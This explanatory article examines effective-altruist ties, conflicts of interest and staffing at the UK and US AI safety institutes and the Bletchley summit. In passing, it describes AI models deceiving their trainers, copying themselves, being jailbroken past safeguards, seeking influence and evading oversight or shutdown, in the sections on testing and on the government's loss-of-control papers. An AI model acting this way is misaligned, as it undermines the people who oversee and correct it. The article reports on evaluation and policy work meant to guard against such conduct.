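# Effective-altruist ties and staffing controversies at the US and UK AI safety institutes

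## What are the two institutes, and what is effective altruism?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Both began in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. Some of their early advisers and staff had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe. Critics thought a small movement was steering public bodies, while defenders thought governments were hiring the few people who had studied the problem.

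### Names and dates

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and in June the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. The responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then had just one AI researcher, as Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, after a term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this put the taskforce "on a permanent footing".

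The White House announced an American institute in the same week, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

| Country | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 |
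| UK | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

Keir Starmer's government chose the present British name, and the Trump administration chose both later American names. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside the agency.

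The US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, though some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but the newest name, CAISSI, does not reflect an official finding that machines have overtaken people.

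### What the institutes do

Testing is the core of the British institute's work. In the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government likened the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik, and the institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing companies' models before release. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, set out four lines of testing:

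- misuse, meaning how far a model helps a human attacker with chemical, biological or cyber weapons
- effects on individuals and society
- the abilities of systems that act semi-autonomously, including whether they can copy themselves, deceive people or build more powerful models
- the strength of the safeguards that developers add

In April 2024 the institute tested publicly available models and found that in some fields they supplied knowledge that could be used for good or harm, but in others they struggled. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, defeated the safeguards. The institute also made Inspect, its software for running such tests, available to anyone, and provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

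The institute also advises ministers, which is less visible work, though some of its advice has recently been made public. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham had the institute publish a letter briefing him on growing risks, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). At the same appearance, Burnham called for an agreement among the G20 countries.

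CAISSI has a narrower and more commercial brief. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre works on guidelines and voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. Its 2026 assessments included one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its tasks also include representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which has no counterpart in the British institute's founding aims.

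### Powers and budgets

Neither institute is a regulator. The British one "will not make government policy", as the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* when the institute opened. Its access to unreleased models dates from Bletchley, where nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. No statute requires them to do so. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies therefore need not hand over a model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the institute judges a model dangerous and they disagree. The committee praised the institute's work and asked for statutory powers of access, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop deployment.

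The American arrangement also depends on companies' goodwill. Under Biden, the leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the institute. In September 2026, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the same Associated Press report that described Trump's request, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials also told the AP that CAISSI's managers had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political pressure on the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and prominence.

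Because the institutes cannot block a model, they have influence mainly through the risks they choose to test for and what they tell ministers and companies. Their leaders and researchers make those choices, so the views of these staff matter more than they would in an agency that applies detailed rules.

The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That ratio fits DSIT's (2025) plan, which allotted the British institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. Burnham merged DSIT with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

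The gap is set to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, the money would bring the institute's budget to £90 million a year, roughly twelve times the American one. This comparison somewhat overstates Britain's lead, because CAISI can draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST and coordinates tests with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The US government therefore spends more on examining AI than CAISI's $10 million.

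### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism began as an approach to charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026) recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the founders treated giving as a mathematical problem, asking how many lives each dollar could save or how much good it could do. The movement is small and highly educated. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, the average age was 32, about 69% were men and 70% leaned left. The movement has no formal membership, so "ties" to it is a loose term that can cover someone who took the giving pledge, accepted a grant, or once worked for an organisation that accepted one.

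The movement's method led it from malaria to AI. Effective altruists look for large problems that few others work on and where extra effort makes a difference. A project that lowered the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten thousand would save an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people alive (8 billion × 0.0001), which very few charities can match. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, also counts everyone who might live later, perhaps for millions of years, which makes the expected gain far larger than anything a health charity could achieve. In *The Precipice* (2020) Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, against one in a thousand for nuclear war. Hardly anyone worked on AI risk when the movement took it up, so each new researcher or dollar seemed to make a large difference.

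The weak point in this calculation is the probability, because nobody can measure a reduction of one in ten thousand in the risk of extinction. When the stakes are this large, a guess about that tiny number determines the result. Critics add that such calculations make harms to people alive today look trivial. But the case for worrying about AI does not depend on longtermism. The figure of 800,000 leaves out everyone not yet born, and someone who thinks the danger is near and fairly likely can take it seriously without a theory about future generations.

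Many effective altruists kept working on global health or animal welfare. Those who turned to AI often took jobs at the companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They believed AI could bring great benefits but might destroy humanity unless someone found a way to ensure it followed human instructions and values. Opponents call them "doomers", a disparaging label for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

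These arguments often refer to existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and the differences matter. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A brilliant but unreliable system could fail to meet that definition for years.

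Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), British ministers described it as autonomous systems that "evade human oversight". Loss of control differs from misuse, where a person directs the harm. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and resisted shutdown for a week, that would be a loss of control but not an existential catastrophe, and the agent need not be an AGI. A government scientist can therefore study loss of control without holding any view on human extinction.

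### Open Philanthropy and FTX

Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell, which rates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to its own *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion of the couple's giving to global health, animal causes, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself, among other areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its grantees include the Center for AI Safety. Because AI safety is a small field, a funder of that size is hard to avoid, and an expert could easily have a financial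 link to Open Philanthropy without sharing its founders' philosophy.

The movement briefly had a second major funder in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had taken up MacAskill's suggestion to earn a fortune in order to give it away. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which counted reducing risks from AI among its main aims and had MacAskill as an adviser. FTX collapsed that November when it could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. The fund's staff resigned within days, and its grantees lost money they had counted on. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

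The fraud was not the movement's doing, and its leaders condemned it, but it seriously damaged the movement's reputation. Bankman-Fried had been its most famous donor, and critics asked whether judging everything by its expected good had helped him excuse enormous risks with other people's money. The collapse left Open Philanthropy as the dominant funder of AI safety, which made the field look even more like the project of a single group of people. Hogarth's taskforce started work seven months later. By then, opponents could use a link to effective altruism as an attack, though most politicians had known little about the movement a year earlier. This kind of attack continues. In September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

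## Who advised and staffed the UK Frontier AI Taskforce, and which of their ties drew criticism?

Eleven weeks into its work, on 7 September 2023, Hogarth's taskforce published its first progress report, which announced an advisory board of seven (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Three members worked for the government on national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, brought experience of public services.

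Two members were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which tried to make models do what people intend, and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was an investor who had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies. He was also Sunak's joint representative for the Bletchley summit and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

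The report named three researchers. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan research before the summit in a role that Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* called consultative. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join DSIT in April, was the only AI researcher Hogarth found there in June.

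The taskforce also had six partner organisations. ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, had examined whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and adapt without help. The partners also included Redwood Research, a small non-profit that studied AI alignment, and RAND, a large American policy research organisation. The Center for AI Safety was to help the taskforce reach other scientists. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, worked on AI's role in hacking. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society.

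### How many had ties to effective altruism?

Seven of these sixteen people and organisations had a tie to the movement's funders or institutions, by a rough count based on grant and job records.

| Group | Documented tie | No reported tie |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board (7) | Bengio, Christiano | Clifford, Collins, Keast-Butler, Stokes-Lampard, van Someren |
| Named researchers (3) | Krueger | Gal, Rajkumar |
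| Partners (6) | ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, RAND, Redwood Research | Collective Intelligence Project, Trail of Bits |
| Total (16) | 7 | 9 |

The ties vary widely in strength. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, while Bengio's research group had only received a grant from it. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Redwood Research, a young organisation with few other sources of money. RAND also took $25 million from Open Philanthropy, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece. However, most of RAND's funding has come from US government contracts for decades.

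The ties were also concentrated among the taskforce's AI researchers and the partners whose work centred on catastrophic risks. Three of the five researchers and all four of those partners had one, while the security officials and the doctor had none. So effective altruists and their grantees were a minority of the taskforce, but a majority of the outside experts it consulted about AI catastrophe.

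Three contractors joined the taskforce's partners in October: Advai, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems; Gryphon Scientific, a life sciences consultancy; and Faculty, a British AI company. CFOtech UK reported that Faculty's job was to measure how far a language model could help a novice do harm. At the end of the month, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added two more partners in its second progress report, bringing the total to eleven. They were OpenMined, which builds tools for giving outsiders controlled access to data and models, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who train them and was helping the taskforce study loss of control.

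### What did The Citizens allege?

In the second half of October 2023, shortly before the summit, a journalistic non-profit called The Citizens published an investigation of the taskforce. The Citizens described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and blamed the combined influence of big technology companies and effective altruism for the summit's focus on existential risk. Byline Times published a shorter version, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Most of the alleged ties can be compared with records the funders published, though whether these people shaped the summit's agenda is a separate question.

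The allegation about Clifford and DeepMind's founders concerned money, not effective altruism. The Citizens reported that two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022, relying on a Business Insider report for the first investment. Hassabis also praised the planned summit in the government's press release.

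The Citizens concluded from this that Clifford was "deep in Google money". That goes too far, because it named the two founders as the investors, not Google, and did not allege that Clifford held any stake in DeepMind, which Google owns. Still, Clifford was advising a body that would test Hassabis's models while on sabbatical from a firm that Hassabis had backed, which gave him a reason to keep Hassabis's goodwill.

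Clifford's closeness to AI companies became an issue again in 2026. By then he had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that he joined Anthropic on 2 September as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Officials had known of the job since 31 July. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials had agreed in August that Clifford could keep both posts if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

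Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA so that the Anthropic job did not become "a distraction" (also reported in Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Stan thought the facts fitted either version. McDonald let him stay until 6 November for a handover, ruled out any partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime, and asked officials to consider stricter procedures.

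All this supports The Citizens' worry about industry much better than its worry about effective altruism. Onwurah objected to someone with what she called a "global lobbying role" chairing a public funder of AI research, and she would have had the same objection to a job at Google. We also can't tell from a job Clifford took in 2026 whether he favoured any company in 2023.

**Krueger's grants.** Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The Citizens listed five amounts, which add up to $2.34 million:

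- $1 million and $250,000 from Open Philanthropy
- $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund
- $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund

The grants were real, but it is misleading to say Krueger received them "personally". Open Philanthropy paid the $250,000 over four years to the University of Cambridge, through its American fundraising arm, for Krueger's machine learning research. The Long-Term Future Fund's $200,000 bought computing resources for his research group, according to the fund's grant page, *David Krueger*. The fund made the grant because the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, a serious shortage for a laboratory that trains AI models. The Citizens also missed a $140,050 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, for its collaboration with Krueger.

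Research money benefits an academic even when a university holds it, because it pays for students and equipment and helps the academic's career. But it is poor evidence of what the academic believes. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Krueger among many recipients, including David Blei of Columbia, Dan Klein of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford, all well-known machine learning researchers. The recipients as a whole could not reasonably be called a movement.

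Krueger's unpaid and freelance connections are better evidence that he was close to effective altruism. The Citizens reported that he had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, and a commenter mentioned his work with it in 2017 in an online forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*. The Citizens also wrote that Krueger had helped obtain an Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he had studied under Bengio. The only support for this in the forum discussion is a "rumor" that he was among the main people pushing for safety research there.

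According to The Citizens, Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. These claims are all true and come from Open Philanthropy's own grant page (2017), which disclosed that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, both advised it and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

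The grant paid OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal of general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with another director. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from the work it funded. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group that worked only on reducing risks.

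The conflict of interest was more serious than The Citizens suggested. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, and based that judgement "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom were OpenAI employees. A charity that takes advice from a grantee's employees about whether the grantee deserves $30 million has an obvious problem, even if it discloses the fact. But the problem was Open Philanthropy's, arose six years before the taskforce existed, and involved no British public money.

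Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board while ARC, which he had co-founded and which Karnofsky advised, was one of the taskforce's partners. The taskforce announced both roles in the same report without explaining how it would keep them separate. The Citizens also asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and DSIT did not answer.

Christiano's belief in effective altruism is easy to show, since he had openly supported it on its forums and his own blogs. His forecasts about AI caused more trouble in Washington than in London. Byline Times also reported that he was a director of Ought, a non-profit that received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022. His directorship does not suggest that he knew of the fraud or gained from it.

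Ties like these became harder to check soon after the OpenAI grant. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default and removed most of its old disclosures from its website because, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. The disclosure on the OpenAI page is one of the few it left up. If a later grant page lists no relationships, that is therefore very weak evidence that none existed.

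Bengio was scientific director of Mila, an institute with many researchers. Google gave Mila $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and another $1.5 million in 2022. The Citizens took these figures from Mila's and Google's own announcements.

The Citizens also looked at Element AI, which Bengio co-founded in 2016. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for $230 million and agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio. He stayed on as a research adviser to ServiceNow, which sells software to the NHS and several British ministries. He therefore had a personal financial link to a government supplier, although ServiceNow was not among the companies whose frontier models the taskforce set out to test.

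Bengio's tie to effective altruist money got less attention. The Citizens brought up the $2.4 million Mila grant under Krueger's name, but Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) allocates $1.6 million of it to Bengio and his co-investigators, and the other $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Google gave Mila far more than Open Philanthropy did. If funding determined Bengio's opinions, one would expect him to have sided with Google, yet in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Citizens answered this kind of objection by arguing that large companies gain when attention moves from present harms to distant ones. That might explain why a company would welcome Bengio's warnings, but it doesn't explain why he made them.

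### What did Ian Hogarth believe, and what did he own?

The Citizens did not call Hogarth an effective altruist, although he had published more alarming views about AGI than most of the people it did criticise. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he wrote a Financial Times essay titled *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it, a much higher bar than OpenAI's definition of AGI. He warned that such a machine could destroy humanity or make it obsolete, and that a few companies were racing to build it without democratic oversight.

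He wrote more cautiously as chair. In the second progress report he said that more capable systems "may significantly augment risks" and gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. Loss of human control was one of four themes for the taskforce's demonstrations at the summit, along with misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress. AGI came up once, in a description of a new recruit's previous job.

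Hogarth's investments were a more conventional problem, because he had money in several companies that the taskforce might examine. When the UK government appointed him, it promised in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), four holdings fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold three of them and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which became one of the taskforce's contractors, although DSIT had not required him to.

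The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, regardless of what they were worth on the day of sale, so he had no reason to use the post to push up their value. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had invested in, and to keep what he learned in government separate from his outside interests.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, the venture capital firm he had co-founded, and stepped back only from its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. These terms were specific and fairly strict, though they leave some room for doubt because a venture investor can profit indirectly from knowing where AI is heading. Their weakness was secrecy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not publish them until 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started, so The Citizens could not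 have checked them.

### How did the government reply, and whom did it hire next?

The government said little about anyone else. In its first progress report, the taskforce promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflicts of interest policy and the standard business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs people may take after they leave government. Byline Times reported that DSIT did not reply when asked what this meant in practice, and did not respond to a request for comment on the investigation as a whole. The public therefore never learned whether Christiano had to step aside when the taskforce dealt with ARC or OpenAI, or Clifford when it dealt with DeepMind. When the chair of a parliamentary committee asked about Clifford in 2026, a minister answered in two weeks with a detailed list of restrictions.

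Hogarth defended his hiring in general terms. He argued in the first report that without technical experts in government, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Such experts were scarce, and the taskforce could not match the companies' salaries, so it had to attract people who cared about its mission. He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October.

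The argument about scarcity is a good one, but the measure was biased. In 2023 people gained experience of frontier AI mostly at the companies that built it or at safety organisations that tested it, many of which relied on Open Philanthropy. A taskforce that counted years of that experience would draw people from both, even if nobody there cared about effective altruism. A decade spent studying discrimination by welfare algorithms might not have counted.

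The Citizens had asked why the taskforce did not choose experts "with a different outlook" on AI. On 30 October the taskforce announced two recruits with very different backgrounds, Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury. Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on AGI governance, including regulation and safety protocols for future systems. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI's effects on society. That summer she had helped lead a large public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants tried to make chatbots misbehave.

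Only Leung stayed, and by May 2024 was chief technology officer, as the AI Safety Institute (2024) announced. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute and Chowdhury, whom he had announced as a research director, would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Krueger left the same month, after about six months, and went back to academic work and advocacy.

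Among the institute's other appointments in February 2024, Geoffrey Irving, who had led an AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, became a research director, as did Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist whose job was to lead the work on AI's effects on society. These appointments weaken a criticism that could be made of the institute, that it had room for people who worried about AGI but not for those who studied present harms.

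## Did advisers who feared catastrophe set the agenda of the Bletchley summit?

Sunak announced the summit in early June 2023, before Hogarth took charge of the taskforce and three months before the taskforce named its advisers. Downing Street had already heard fears of an AI catastrophe. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats" as well as disinformation and national security. Within a week the same three executives had signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak made the announcement.

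Effective altruist money played a part in this, since Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. But Sunak also heard the warning in person from the people building the technology, so he didn't depend on advisers for it.

### Why only frontier AI?

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal talks on the summit in early September. Sunak's two representatives, Clifford and Jonathan Black (a former deputy national security adviser), began discussions with other countries and the leading AI companies.

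The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the event to frontier AI, which it defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. It included specialised systems only if they were dangerous, such as models for bioengineering. The organisers chose to focus on two risks, misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

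British officials gave other governments the same reason, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. This division of labour was sensible as long as the other forums dealt with the issues left to them. It also meant that world leaders met to discuss the risks of future systems, while the summit only referred to work elsewhere on bias and automation.

### What did the critics object to?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated the letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed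 opportunity”*). Some members of the House of Lords also signed, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*.

The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people sacked by an algorithm or profiled by a lender according to their postcode. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions had been "denied proper representation". Damini Satija of Amnesty International UK objected that a week earlier Sunak had praised AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters without mentioning research that found such tools discriminatory and often misused.

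These critics blamed industry, and neither announcement of the letter mentions effective altruism. Journalists made the charge against the advisers. Byline Times, citing a story in Politico, linked Christiano's Alignment Research Center to worries about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda.

Even the word "frontier" was disputed. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body for "frontier" models, meaning models more capable than existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, called "frontier" a "moving-target term" that exempted current products from regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports.

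Strait was right about the companies' definition. The British one was wider, because it also included models that only matched the best available, such as GPT-4. But neither definition covered most of the software that screens job applicants or scores loans, which is far less advanced than frontier models.

### What did the government's papers contain?

What officials wrote for the summit is the best test of the claim that catastrophe dominated it. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper released on 25 October 2023, sorts risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. By a rough word count, the sections on societal harms and loss of control are about equally long, and the one on misuse is longer. The societal harms include false information, lost jobs, and bias in recruitment, lending and healthcare.

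"AGI" and "extinction" appear only in the notes, though the main text does discuss future AI agents that would roughly meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. Officials added that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match humans' general abilities within twenty years.

The officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or work better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. This could happen without any system being hostile, and the officials compared it to climate change, which is hard to stop even when many people see it happening. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence, either because a malicious user told it to or because it has a goal its developers never intended. The system would also have to be capable enough to overcome people's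 countermeasures.

The officials saw early signs of the relevant abilities. For example, models could keep up a lie in simple games, and AI agents could do some of the tasks involved in copying themselves. But the officials judged these abilities too weak to pose a significant risk at the time, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The notes are the best textual evidence of the movement's influence. They cite Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* on gradual loss of control, which the essay likewise pairs with AI systems that seek influence. They also cite ARC Evals for research on AI agents, and four people who worked at Open Philanthropy: Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith.

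Still, anyone writing about loss of control in 2023 would have had to cite some of these people, because few others had worked out the argument in detail. The officials also cited opponents, including an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna that urged readers to focus on real harms rather than "end-of-humanity hype". Christiano and Bengio sat on the paper's eight-member review panel, but so did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The panel only commented on the text, and the paper did not represent the panel's views or government policy.

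The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its officials began consulting experts in April 2023, before Sunak announced the summit, and the annex names about fifty of them. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, more than at any other organisation. The list omits Christiano, Bengio, Clifford and Hogarth but includes others who worried about catastrophe, such as Geoffrey Hinton and two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

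The annex defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. Experts' estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The officials warned that many people predicting its early arrival had a commercial interest in it, and concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", since a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. Of their five scenarios for 2030, only one featured a product that its maker called AGI. The others included mass unemployment in some industries, a wave of AI-assisted fraud, and a decade in which AI disappointed its investors.

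They wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to gain control of something like weapons or financial systems, defeat people's attempts to limit the damage and avoid being switched off.

That claim is weak because it gives no probability and could also be true of many dangers that nobody takes seriously. Newspapers made it sound stronger. City AM's *No10* put the existential threat in its headline and "highly unlikely" later in the story.

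The annex gave seven paragraphs to present harms and eleven to existential risk, because its subject was the future and other reports covered the present. But the officials also warned that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", which most signatories of the open letter could have agreed with.

The Government Office for Science remained concerned about serious harm from AI after the government changed. In June 2026, under Labour, it published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which found that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if the government did not intervene, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. This wording is firmer than the 2023 wording and is hard to attribute to Sunak's advisers from that year.

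### What did the delegates discuss and agree?

The programme was broader than the introduction had suggested. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 16 October, lists four roundtables on risks for the first day, one each on misuse, unpredictable jumps in ability, loss of control, and harms to society, including bias, election disruption and global inequality. Four more dealt with what companies, governments and scientists should do. The open letter can't have caused this change, because it came two weeks later, though ministers had been hearing similar complaints for weeks.

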